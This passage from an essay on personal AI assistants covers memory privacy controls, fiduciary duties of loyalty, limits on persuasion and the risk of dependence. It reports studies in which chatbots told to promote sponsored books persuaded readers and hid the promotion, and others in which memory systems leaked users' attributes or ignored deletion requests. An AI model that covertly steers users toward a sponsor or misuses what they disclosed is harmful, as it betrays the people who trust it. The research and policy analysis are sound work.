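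Their prototype, FENCE, turns these categories into standing rules that keep such information out of persistent memory. All 15 rules start switched on, and the user can switch off any she doesn't want. Suppose Ana types that she has been crying at her desk and asks whether to see a doctor. A small language model running locally labels the message as health information and emotional vulnerability. The software compares those labels with her rules, finds a match, and marks the whole conversation "Vanishing".

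The main model still reads what Ana wrote and answers her question, but nothing from the conversation enters memory. After 24 hours, the software deletes the conversation from the application's database, though Ana can extend this to three days or a week. A banner shows her which categories triggered the rule. She can switch the conversation to "Protected", which keeps it in her history but out of memory, or to "Normal", which lets the assistant remember it.

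The existing controls require her to act at a different moment.

| Control | When the user acts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off | Once | Loses the personalisation she wanted too |
| Deleting items | After each unwanted memory forms | She has to find every item |
| Temporary chat | Before the conversation starts | No help if she discloses something unexpectedly |
| Standing rule | Once, with exceptions later | Depends on software recognising the category |

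Deleting a conversation in Claude, as in ChatGPT, does not remove the memories the assistant formed from it. Users can switch memory off for a single chat, but only before sending the first message, so the option rarely helps with disclosures they did not plan.

FENCE depends on accurate labels. On a test set of 1,300 messages, the local model found 82 percent of the category labels that a majority of three researchers had assigned, and 68 percent of the labels it applied were correct. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a larger commercial model, found 94 percent with similar precision. Both models therefore tend to protect too much. Xu and colleagues accept this bias because a user can restore something useful more easily than she can undo an unwanted memory. The bias is a bigger problem in a chat that has run for months, because one sensitive remark excludes the whole conversation. Protecting individual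 passages would avoid this, but the software would have to make more judgements and could get more of them wrong.

The rules cover only the assistant's memory. The company may still train on the message, let staff read it or lose it in a breach. Xu and colleagues place all three outside FENCE's scope. Their prototype uses Google's Gemini to write the replies.

Claude, a commercial assistant, has a rule similar to the standing rule. By default it does not store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics, and it never stores certain details, such as immigration status, even on request. Anthropic chooses the categories, and the user gets one switch for all the sensitive subjects. Xu and colleagues note that Anthropic's public list does not name emotional vulnerability or career-sensitive circumstances, so Claude might well store Ana's remark at breakfast.

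### One diagnosis, two settings

Category rules are crude because the same fact can be welcome in one setting and damaging in another. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced contextual integrity, which judges each flow of information by the norms of its setting. Her *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) defines such a norm by five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the condition on which it passes (the "transmission principle").

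Suppose that in March Ana asks her assistant about the side effects of an antidepressant. In November she asks it to draft a job application, and the draft explains a gap in her CV as leave for depression. The information is still medical and still about Ana, but the recipient is now a prospective employer instead of a source of health advice, and the information is for use in a hiring decision instead of being held in confidence. Applicants normally choose which illnesses to mention, so sharing the information this way breaks the norm under which she spoke, even though she agreed to the memory feature and the assistant stored the fact lawfully.

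Nissenbaum accepts some breaks with custom. She judges them by the interests of everyone affected, ethical and political values, and the purpose of the setting. An employer may have an interest in knowing about a worker's health, but patients who fear exposure lie to their doctors or avoid them, which defeats the purpose of healthcare. People might likewise lie to an assistant about their health or avoid asking it questions. But if Ana were asking an employer for a later start because of her medication, mentioning it could be appropriate. Nissenbaum rejects the idea that privacy means secrecy or data minimisation.

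*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical case. National law allows a cancer survivor not to declare her illness. She tells a chatbot that she fears the cancer will return, and later asks it to help with an insurance form. The draft never mentions cancer, but it refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break, and the insurer's software rates her as a higher risk. Every step is lawful, and no one repeats her words. She could have caught the problem by reading the draft closely, but the hints are easy to miss.

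Ordinary memory search makes such mistakes likely, because a period of sick leave is close in meaning to a gap in a CV. KC and colleagues want systems to store each fact with the limits of the setting in which it was shared, and to enforce those limits at retrieval. Leaving the model to decide what to reveal has worked badly. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested this with *CIMemories*, a benchmark of invented users with more than 100 stored attributes each. Leading models of the time leaked attributes inappropriately at rates of up to 69 percent.

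The theory only partly supports user control, though. Nissenbaum treats the subject's consent as one of many possible transmission principles, and she objects to making control the sole test of privacy. Ana's control of the file, for example, does not protect the privacy of her partner, whose words are in it too.

### What the assistant works out for itself

Ana may never mention depression, but the assistant could infer it from her sleep, her cancelled lunches and her increasingly short replies. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026), in *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready*, argues that data protection law deals mainly with collection, meaning what a company gathered, whether the person consented and how long the company keeps it. But a chatbot can learn from hesitations and recurring themes that someone is lonely, even if they never say so. He would therefore ask whether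 a system drew sensitive inferences, whether it needed them and whether it used them to shape the person's behaviour, an approach he calls inference protection.

Acceptable uses of an inference probably have to be distinguished from unacceptable ones mainly by his test of necessity. An assistant that encourages Ana to ring a friend shapes her behaviour, and so does one that times an advertisement for the evening when her mood is lowest. Only the first plausibly needs the inference for her benefit.

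Talebirad and colleagues propose that inferences the system retains should get the same protection as the data they came from, and that permission to collect a signal should not include permission to draw every conclusion from it. Ana could allow sleep tracking for scheduling but not for diagnosis. Xu and colleagues would also apply standing rules to anything before it enters memory, whether it came from a chat or a connected service. Otherwise the assistant could reconstruct from Ana's email what she had kept out of the conversation.

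Even that would miss an inference that the model makes again each time and never stores, so Ana would find nothing to delete. Chesterman's question about use still applies, but to answer it someone would have to examine how the assistant behaves as well as what its files contain.

### Who does the upkeep?

One objection is that nobody will maintain all this. People already click through cookie notices, and a memory with confidence scores, expiry dates and compartments would need far more attention. Notice and consent assumes that people can understand everything relevant at the moment they choose, an underlying flaw that Nissenbaum (2011) identified in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* and that clearer notices do not remove.

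Experience with user-controlled records supports the objection. Stanford HAI says few people adopted earlier personal data stores partly because hosting them was troublesome, and warns that systems which need constant, deliberate input impose a "usability tax". Talebirad and colleagues report that one of them used their prototype for six months, during which the person's daily logs fell from 24 in January to 9 in February before recovering to 31 in May. If a designer of the system can lapse that badly, ordinary users will too. In the FENCE study, only three of fifteen participants found the ordinary memory controls without help.

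Good defaults are the best reply. FENCE replaces a decision about every disclosure with 15 choices, and protects every category by default. Expiry also helps people who forget, because a line in memory disappears unless someone renews it. Ruchika Joshi writes in *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough* that memory is easier to grasp than training data or model weights, because people can look at what an assistant remembers and decide whether they mind.

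A user who never opens the settings gets the rules someone else chose, so for her the case for user control becomes a case for protective defaults, which a company may have little incentive to choose. Claude's memory is on by default for personal accounts, and since August 2026 it has saved topics during a conversation instead of afterwards. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* points out that this removes the pause in which a user might have decided the exchange was not worth keeping. Users who do manage their memory settings also need the software to carry out their requests, and *HEAMS* (2026), a test of six memory systems, found that requests to delete or edit memories usually fail.

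## The case for restricting advice: loyalty to the user and limits on persuasion

Suppose Ana never manages to delete the line about leaving her job. She should fear most that somebody will use it to influence her, for example by timing job offers for evenings when she is tired. Some reformers would let an assistant keep such information but restrict how it is used. Legal scholars propose a duty of loyalty, a legal duty to act in the interests of the person who trusts you and not to use what you know against them. Louis Rosenberg, who built an early augmented-reality system in 1992, wants to ban influence loops, which use a person's reactions to refine the next attempt at persuasion. His ban would apply even when the advice serves the user's interests.

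### What a loyal company would owe

A patient usually cannot check a surgeon's advice, so the law treats the surgeon as a fiduciary, someone who must put the patient's interests first and avoid profiting at her expense. *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (Balkin, 2014) extended this idea to online companies by treating personal information as the valuable thing that the fiduciary holds. Such a company could not use a user's information against her, even if it had never promised not to in its terms of service. Balkin later listed three duties, of confidentiality, care and loyalty, and wanted them to apply to any company that received the data.

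Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, wanted to reconcile privacy rules with the First Amendment. The amendment may protect a stranger who reveals or exploits what he knows about Ana, but it generally does not protect her doctor, because the relationship between them creates duties. If online companies stood in a similar relationship to their customers, the law could restrict what they do with personal data without violating free speech. Balkin thought the duties should depend on what a service does and how much dependence it encourages, whatever the company's size, and he did not want to hold Facebook to the standards of a psychotherapist. By that test, an agent that reads someone's email and suggests what to do next is a better candidate for such duties than most of the services he was writing about in 2014.

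Richards and Hartzog (2022), in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, distinguish two kinds of loyalty. A lawyer advises her clients but follows their instructions, even foolish ones. The trustee of a teenage orphan may refuse to buy a sports car and spend the money on education instead. Richards and Hartzog choose the trustee's kind of loyalty for online companies, because most customers know little about the technology and the companies hold much more power. Under this duty, a company could not design its tools or process data in ways that conflict with a customer's best interests. The duty would arise when a company invites a customer's trust, controls her data and what she sees, and she exposes her vulnerabilities in return. All of these conditions hold for Ana's pendant.

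Loyalty to a user's best interests can conflict with her autonomy. If Ana asks her assistant to order cigarettes, an obedient assistant would order them, but one that serves her best interests might refuse. A company would then have overruled an adult about her own life. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, discusses a similar request, for tips on the best vape, and concludes that the assistant may warn the user but can still answer, and should refuse only egregious requests. Erickson admits that this boundary is hard to draw and suggests considering how severe and likely the harm is, and whether it falls on other people. Another option is to judge loyalty by the aims Ana endorses. If she asked last month for help to stop smoking, the assistant can remind her of that before it places the order.

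Recent proposals apply the duty to AI agents more narrowly. In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) place the duty on the companies that develop and deploy an agent, since software has no legal personality and no assets to pay damages. The duty would cover only tasks that the user has delegated, and it has four parts:

- The companies disclose referral fees and other commercial ties that could influence the agent.
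- They do not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
- They use data from a task only to carry it out, unless the user gives informed consent to more.
- They obtain the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, such as financial ones.

A travel agent of this kind could not quietly book an affiliated hotel when a cheaper one had better reviews. Tying the duty to a task makes it less vague and less paternalistic, but it may not cover unprompted advice, such as the job listings Ana's assistant sent her when she had delegated nothing. Erickson's version would cover the listings because it depends on the assistant acting as her confidant and adviser. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, similarly makes the duty depend on how a company markets and designs a system, how the system presents itself, and how far users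 rely on it.

Applying the law of agency to software also raises the question of who the agent is, because that law assumes two parties. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an AI agent does. Binding both developer and deployer ensures that somebody is responsible, but a court would still have to work out which of them caused the bad advice. Bad advice is also hard to detect. Someone who ends up in the worse hotel never sees the better one, and her loss is probably too small to justify a lawsuit. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want to supplement private suits by having companies report incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency.

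### Can a company be loyal to users and shareholders?

The best-known attack on the idea comes from two law professors, one of whom, Lina Khan, later chaired that commission. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) note that directors of American companies already owe loyalty to shareholders. Facebook's shareholders profit when the company exploits what it knows about users, so if the law also required loyalty to users, the directors could satisfy one duty only by violating the other. Khan and Pozen expect that, unless legislators said which duty came first, the duty to shareholders would prevail and the duty to users would shrink until it no longer threatened the firm's value.

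Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that this misreads corporate law. The new duty would bind the company, and directors must pursue profit within the company's legal limits. In Delaware, where most of the relevant companies are incorporated, directors who intentionally make a company break the law can be personally liable, even if the violation was profitable. Tuch also points to Goldman Sachs and the asset manager BlackRock, which often act as fiduciaries for their customers while their directors owe loyalty to shareholders. Courts have not found the two sets of duties incompatible.

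Khan and Pozen also doubt that a company can be a fiduciary when its business depends on acting against its users' interests. Tuch answers that the temptation to be disloyal is often the reason for imposing fiduciary duties. He concedes that advocates need to say more precisely what they want. He also concedes that a strict duty might reduce a company's income, but he does not think this counts against the duty if the income came from disloyalty.

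Tuch seems to have the stronger argument about corporate law. In a blog post on the article, Pozen (2019) repeats its other warning, that the fiduciary model invites "an enervating complacency" about the power of platforms and distracts from bolder regulation. This worry is harder to dismiss because it is a prediction about politics, which no reading of Delaware law can refute. For assistants, much depends on who pays the company. A company funded by subscriptions can afford to recommend the cheaper hotel, while one funded by commissions loses revenue each time it does. A duty weak enough to leave the commission-funded business intact would probably not change its advice much.

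### The thermostat and the person

Rosenberg is concerned more with a technique than with who profits. He describes a system that tries to influence a person, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics, and repeats the process until it achieves its objective. In his thermostat comparison, the sponsor's objective is the temperature setting, the assistant's words are the heater, and the person is the room.

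In one of his examples, a man who wants a new car sits in a coffeehouse wearing augmented-reality glasses. While he looks away, the glasses add a virtual couple at the next table. The couple chat about nothing in particular until his eyes and pupils show that he is listening, then mention how much they like their new car. When he perks up at the engine, they talk about performance, and they drop the sound system when his attention fades. The man believes he overheard two real strangers and never learns that a carmaker paid for the conversation.

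An assistant could run the same loop without inventing anyone, though no product is known to do so. Muse's sample note about late-night nudges is the result of the loop's second step, stored for use in the third. A billboard, by contrast, cannot detect that it is failing to persuade a particular driver and try something else. Rosenberg's ban would cover any real-time loop in which an AI agent tries to optimise its persuasive effect on a person. The EU already prohibits some manipulative AI that causes significant harm, but Rosenberg's ban would not require proof of harm.

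He also wants assistants to announce when they begin promoting something for a third party, and to name the sponsor. He argues in an essay for VentureBeat that people will come to trust the voice in their ear because it will be useful for most of the day, and may not notice when its objective changes from helping them to influencing them. In an earlier VentureBeat essay, he went further and called for a ban, or very strict limits, on all interactive advertising in conversation.

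The ban is difficult to define because a good mathematics tutor also responds to a frown by trying another explanation. Rosenberg accepts that tutors and personal assistants could use some of the same techniques for good, such as matching a person's rhythm of speech, and wants regulators to allow positive uses. He does not say precisely how a rule would distinguish a tutor from a salesman. The ban is also difficult to enforce. Inspectors could search a company's files for success rates, but a language model that can read old chats can identify which approach worked without anyone calculating a rate. Inspectors would therefore have to test how the assistant behaves over many conversations.

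### Three wordings, two purposes

An example shows where the two proposals differ. Over two months, Ana's assistant makes her the same suggestion 60 times, rotating among three wordings and using each 20 times. She accepts twice with the first wording (10 percent), three times with the second (15 percent) and eight times with the third (40 percent). The assistant then uses only the third. If her habits stay the same, she will accept about 24 of the next 60 suggestions, up from 13.

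The evidence for this switch is weak. If the second and third wordings worked equally well, a gap this large would still appear by chance about one time in six. But the assistant loses almost nothing when a message fails, so it can act on weak evidence.

Suppose first that a sponsor is selling a sleep supplement. One wording mentions the price and another the ingredients. The third arrives after a bad night and tells Ana that she cannot go on like this. Rosenberg's ban forbids the campaign because all four steps are there. The duty of loyalty forbids it as well, because the company is using Ana's sleep records to sell her something for its own gain. (If the supplement worked and the company had told her about its commission, the loyalty case would be less clear. The ban would still apply.)

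Now suppose that Ana has asked for help to stop smoking, and the assistant suggests waiting ten minutes before lighting a cigarette. The first wording cites the risk of cancer, the second gives the amount of money she has saved, and the third reminds her that she wants to run a race with her sister in June. The numbers and the technique are the same as before, so Rosenberg's ban, read literally, would forbid this too, although the duty of loyalty would allow it because Ana chose the goal and nobody is profiting at her expense. If the ban prevented the assistant from switching wordings, Ana would delay about eleven fewer cigarettes over the next 60 cravings.

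An obvious fix is to ban loops only when someone other than the user chose the target. In most houses, for example, the residents set the thermostat. This would allow the smoking assistant, but regulators would then have to find out whose target the system is really pursuing, and the duty of loyalty raises the same question. The system may be pursuing both the user's target and the company's. A company that charges Ana monthly for help with smoking has some interest in her never fully quitting. Erickson's fiduciary would have to put her wellbeing ahead of keeping her engaged.

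### What makes influence manipulative

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead draw the line at manipulation, which they define in "Online Manipulation" (2019) as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. A persuader offers reasons the other person can see and assess. A coercer removes every acceptable alternative, but the victim knows what is happening. A manipulated person acts for reasons she takes to be her own, without realising that someone else has arranged them.

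The sponsor's campaign is manipulative on this account, since Ana does not know about the testing and the most effective message exploits her exhaustion. The smoking case depends on what she knows. If she agreed to the experiment and can look up which wording worked best, she is using the assistant to influence her own behaviour, much as people put an alarm clock out of reach of the bed. But if the assistant has learned, without telling her, that shame works best just after she has quarrelled with her partner, it is manipulating her, even though the goal is still hers.

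| Use of the three wordings | Ban on influence loops | Duty of loyalty | Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a supplement for a sponsor | Forbidden | Forbidden | Manipulative |
| Stopping smoking, with testing Ana can see | Forbidden | Allowed | Not manipulative |
| Stopping smoking, with secret use of shame | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Manipulative |

The last row is a reason not to rely on loyalty alone. A sensible rule might allow a loop only if the user chose the goal, can see the method and can stop it. This rule would allow the smoking assistant but exclude the supplement and the secret shaming.

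Manipulation is not always hidden, which is why some philosophers reject secrecy as a requirement. Ana may see exactly what the assistant is doing when it brings up her father's lung disease and still find the guilt hard to resist. Influence can also be partly hidden. Ana may learn from a label that somebody paid for a recommendation, but not that the assistant is describing the alternatives unfairly. If the line between manipulation and acceptable influence depends on what people can see, it matters whether telling them makes a difference.

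### Do people notice, and does telling them help?

The closest test of a sponsored assistant is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), in which 2,012 American readers each chose one e-book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search engine. The rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models and promoted the sponsored books in different ways. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score below is the share of those answers that were correct, with zero for anyone who noticed nothing.

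| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

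Random choice would produce about 20 percent, so putting the sponsored books first had little effect, even in a chat, and the increase came from the instructions to persuade. The warning and labels reduced the rate by only 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The groups with and without labels took part about two weeks apart, which somewhat weakens the comparison, and labels may well have a modest effect that the study missed. But they clearly did not bring the rate close to the search engine's.

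The chatbots' methods of persuasion may explain why. They praised almost every sponsored book, but praise did not predict which conversations would succeed. The best predictors of success were warnings about the other books and flat descriptions of them. Users cannot learn this from a label on the sponsored book.

Salvi and colleagues also offered participants a dollar in place of their book. About a third kept the book, whether or not they had been through the sales pitch. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again. In the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points. This comes close to directly testing whether people still endorse a choice once they learn how it came about, and most of those who had kept their book still did. That is mildly reassuring, but the stakes were low. Sponsored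 books were, on average, as good as the others, and the same can't be assumed of a loan or a sleep supplement. The study also covered only one session with an unfamiliar chatbot, while a personal assistant can build trust over months.

Fuller disclosure weakened political persuasion in a British experiment. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Among those who received no disclosure, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated made no meaningful difference (13.1 points), probably because nearly everyone already knew. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its purpose. Their support rose by 6.3 points, about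 half as much.

The two experiments differ in subject and in what they measured, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that telling people what the speaker is trying to do, and how, helps more than labeling what it recommends. Salvi and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why their labels failed. Showing the book buyers the chatbot's sales instructions would be an easy way to test it. If the explanation is right, the announcement that Rosenberg wants should include the objective and the tactics along with the sponsor's name. Even then, half of the effect might remain. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that a company could write a misleading notice and that people may get used to such notices, which is a particular risk with an assistant that speaks up several times a day.

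People were already bad at spotting paid content before chatbots. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026), on advertising disguised as news, cites a study of 800 adults in which only 9 percent recognised such advertisements. People still ask for disclosure. In a small survey for *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), trust and objectivity were the most common concern among 48 people asked about advertising in chatbots.

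Users can defend themselves to some extent. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request for a table defeats sponsored recommendations in twelve language models. If the persuasion relies on uneven descriptions, this may work because a table shows the same facts about every option. But the request only helps people who already suspect something, and they are unlikely to make it when an unrequested suggestion appears on their phone. Salvi and colleagues would prefer to change the system, for example by requiring companies to separate recommendations from commercial objectives and having outsiders audit the hidden instructions.

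### What companies promise now

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and the company was extending the service to 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The advertisements appear on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan. OpenAI chooses them based on the topic of the current conversation and does not use past chats or memories, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. Osmundson (2026) explains in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model works out what the user wants over several messages, and the system then runs an auction among advertisers.

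OpenAI promises to label advertisements clearly, keep them out of emotionally vulnerable conversations, and not let them influence ChatGPT's answers, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The last promise matters more than the labels because, if OpenAI keeps it, the advertisements resemble the books that the neutral chatbot merely put first rather than those that the persuasive chatbot talked people into. Under the promise about memory, advertisers cannot use the stored line about Ana's job to reach her. But if she types in the current conversation that she slept badly again, she depends on the software to detect that this is a bad time to show her an advertisement.

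The same announcement describes tools that let advertisers send their sales data to OpenAI. Advertisers have long shown ads, measured purchases and adjusted their campaigns in response. This is a kind of feedback loop, but it generally works on groups of customers. It would become the kind Rosenberg wants to ban if the system used one person's purchases to adjust how it talks to that person.

Promises of this kind can change quickly. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the advertising rules between March and August 2026. OpenAI now accepts some advertisements in health and finance, two of the areas where bad advice does the most damage. It defends advertising on the grounds that it helps people find products they might otherwise have missed. By the standard of adequate options, that is a real benefit as long as the advertisement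 adds to the user's options and the answer itself stays honest.

Other companies set different limits. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would not carry advertising. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta promised to keep Muse conversations away from advertising. That promise limits what advertisers can learn, but it does not by itself rule out Muse favouring a partner's hotel when it books a trip. Amazon's shopping assistant has a clearer conflict of interest, because Amazon sells many of the goods the assistant recommends and also earns money from advertisers. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that Amazon does not tell users how the assistant weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives.

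Some companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, a model should not steer users to serve an agenda of its own or adopt revenue for OpenAI as a goal. This amounts to a limited duty of loyalty, although users cannot sue over it. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, is closer to the view of Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum. It requires Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and to treat it as a warning sign if it would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. It also allows businesses that build on Claude to restrict what it does for users, but not to turn it against users' basic interests.

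Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026 but had not yet used it in training. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability and above finishing a task, and requires models to accept being shut down. These provisions concern people's power to stop a model, so an assistant could obey all of them and still recommend a sponsor's supplement.

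The book experiment gives some idea of how far such rules constrained models in early 2026. The five models tested included OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Promoting a book that might suit the reader arguably breaks neither company's rules, but hiding the promotion is much harder to reconcile with them. Yet Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the models in any condition, including the one where models were instructed to conceal the promotion. Both companies have since released newer models, and repeating the experiment on them would show whether the rules now have more effect.

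## The case for protecting people's own judgement from dependence

Suppose Ana's assistant records only what she allows, forgets what she tells it to forget, takes no commissions, hides nothing, and gives advice that turns out to be right. Some critics would still worry that she might stop making decisions.

The best-known version of this worry is "The Whispering Earring", a short story in Scott Alexander's (2012) blog post *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*. The earring whispers advice to its wearer, always beginning with "Better for you if you take me off." Its advice is not always the best possible, but it is always better than what the wearer would have chosen alone, and it aims only at the wearer's happiness. The earring advises on major decisions at first, then on bedtimes and breakfast, and eventually on single muscle movements, which the wearer learns to perform without thinking.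 Wearers usually end up rich and beloved, and none of the 274 in the records regretted following the advice. After their deaths, the priests who prepare the bodies find that the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in deliberate thought, has wasted away.

### The argument in four premises

The story can be turned into an argument about assistants:

1. On each occasion the assistant's advice is better than the person's own choice, so it is reasonable to follow it.
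2. A person who keeps following it will gradually stop deciding.
3. A person who stops deciding loses the ability to decide.
4. An autonomous life requires a person to keep that ability and use it, even if someone else's choices would make her happier.

If all four are true, honest, loyal and correct advice can cost a person her autonomy, although no single piece of it wronged her.

In Scott Alexander's story "The Whispering Earring", the earring's advice is always better than what the wearer would have decided herself. No assistant on sale meets that standard, but the argument only needs one that is right often enough for following it to look sensible. A bigger problem is that judging advice by whether it improves today's choices ignores what the person would learn by making her own. One of Alexander's readers asked whether the wearer's judgement would have grown without the earring. That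 may explain the earring's first whisper, which advises her to take it off. All its later advice assumes she will keep wearing it, so she could be right to follow each later suggestion and still wrong to have kept the earring on.

The second step is not logically necessary, but *Gradual Disempowerment at the Scale of One User*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests a mechanism. Each success makes the assistant look more reliable and unaided judgement look less worth the effort, so the person delegates more, practises less and has still more reason to delegate. The essayist had let a phone pick a restaurant and rephrase an email, and later that week could not clearly tell which decisions they had made and which they had only approved. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposed framework for governing humanlike AI, adds that a person who delegates in this way stops forming their own reasons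 and stops consulting people who might disagree.

People can interrupt this process. In *Sadly the Whispering Earring*, a user keeps a diary with Claude and is finally finishing tasks put off for years. The user would ask Claude for feedback on job offers but keep control of the choice. Another of Alexander's readers would wear the earring a day or two a week, and take it off for a month if it gave an order without a plausible reason. The second premise describes a tendency, and only experiments can show how strong it is.

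The wasted brains in "The Whispering Earring" exaggerate the third premise. *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of "The Whispering Earring"*, a defence of the earring, points out that real brains do not shrink like this even after decades in a coma. A milder version of the premise is plausible. In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, the philosopher John Danaher (2018) grants that people who hand over a task probably get worse at it, but he questions whether that matters. His bank's software tracks his spending, so he no longer tries to keep count, and he saves more money each month. He argues that the loss would support a general objection only if it spread beyond the task or destroyed an ability so valuable that life would be much worse without it. Deciding what one wants may be such an ability, because people use it in every part of life, including when they choose which tasks to hand over.

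Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. The essayist who defends the earring suspects its critics of a "moralization of friction", meaning that they treat effort as good in itself. The essayist takes stimulants for ADHD and doesn't think that relying on a drug to get started betrays the self. If the earring preserves a person's goals, relationships and judgements and makes her more effective, the essayist would count it as an upgrade. When a reader expressed a similar view, Alexander asked whether they would swallow a parasitic worm that ate their brain, absorbed their goals and then lived about the same life, only better.

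The worm example mostly tests intuitions about survival, which a theory of autonomy doesn't have to settle. The stimulant example is more useful because the essayist can stop taking them and reconsider, and endorses the medicated self "even when off them". An earring wearer who no longer deliberates can't reconsider, so the lack of recorded regret is weak evidence, as the essayist partly concedes. If autonomy includes the ability to revise one's aims, the earring destroys it even if the wearer is happy.

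Someone who cares only about satisfaction can consistently reject the fourth premise, but many people seem to care about more than satisfaction. *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* describes a hypothetical case in which experts could choose a person's spouse and job, and studies show that people are more satisfied with the experts' choices. Most of us would probably still refuse, though distrust of the experts may be part of the reason. Other people can also have a stake in who decides. Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that judges and doctors who hand high-stakes decisions to AI degrade the dignity of the people concerned, even if the AI always agrees with human experts. Ana has no such professional role, but she may owe it to her partner to do some of her own thinking about a move that affects them both.

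### Maps, doctors and spouses

One objection is that people have always delegated. Drivers follow maps, patients follow doctors, and in many couples one partner handles the money, yet few of them have lost their autonomy. Plato's Socrates complained that writing would weaken memory, and the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead argued in 1911 that civilisation advances as people learn to do more things without thinking. Danaher quotes both, but he does not think Socrates's mistake settles the matter. AI assistants may change how people think in ways that writing did not, and it is too early to know whether they will.

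Ordinary delegation is mostly safe because it has limits. Drivers who follow a map's route still choose where to go. A doctor may know all about a patient's knee but nothing about whether she should quit her job, and the advice stops when the appointment ends. Spouses advise each other on everything, but they disagree, get tired and have lives of their own. Even so, the Prindle Institute (2023), an American ethics centre, compares heavy reliance on technology to a friend who does nothing without a partner's input, which many people would find unhealthy. It cites Kant's view that maturity means thinking for oneself, which it says is compatible with listening to others.

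A general assistant has the doctor's authority, advises on as many parts of life as the spouse does, and is always available. Gabriel and colleagues also worry that assistants may flatter users and agree with them, which would remove the resistance that leads people to question their assumptions. So the long history of delegation is more reassuring about a navigation app than about the assistant that reads Ana's email.

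### Three kinds of dependence

Dependence can mean the loss of a skill. If the assistant always checks Ana's contracts, she may forget how to read one, and she may not miss the skill. Danaher discusses the complexity scientist David Krakauer's contrast between the abacus and the calculator. Skilled abacus users can still calculate without the abacus because they have built a mental model of it. People who rely on a calculator are no better at arithmetic when someone takes it away. An assistant could build a skill that people keep, as an abacus does, or leave them no more skilled, as a calculator does.

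Ana could also keep her skills but lose the habit of deciding. She may be able to weigh two job offers but never do it, because a recommendation arrives before she notices that she has a choice. This loss is the closest to the earring case, but a test of her abilities would not detect it.

Finally, she could become unable to manage if the assistant disappeared, even if her abilities hadn't declined. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of a visually impaired person who doesn't register for a programme that helps people get around the city, because an assistant already does this for her. If the company discontinues the assistant, she has no replacement. Emotional reliance creates a similar risk. In 2023, the company Luka discontinued some features of its Replika companions, which users had treated as friends. Gabriel and colleagues think developers whose users depend on them should at least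 take steps to prevent harm before ending a service.

Users can also prepare for losing the assistant, but Danaher points out that this is worthwhile only if the loss is likely enough and bad enough. Suppose Ana could spend 20 hours a year keeping up her skills and records, which would save her 200 hours of trouble if she lost the assistant. Preparing saves her time on average if the yearly chance of losing it is above 20/200, or 10 percent. Danaher thinks total disconnection is relatively rare. But a steep price rise or a locked account could have the same effect, and the calculation leaves out any value Ana finds in doing things herself.

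### A job offer and six designs

Suppose a small firm offers Ana a job and wants an answer by Wednesday. She now earns $62,000 for a five-day week and commutes an hour each way. The firm would pay $56,000 for four days, twenty minutes from her home, but it is only three years old. She asks her assistant whether to accept. Suppose the assistant would recommend accepting, and would be right.

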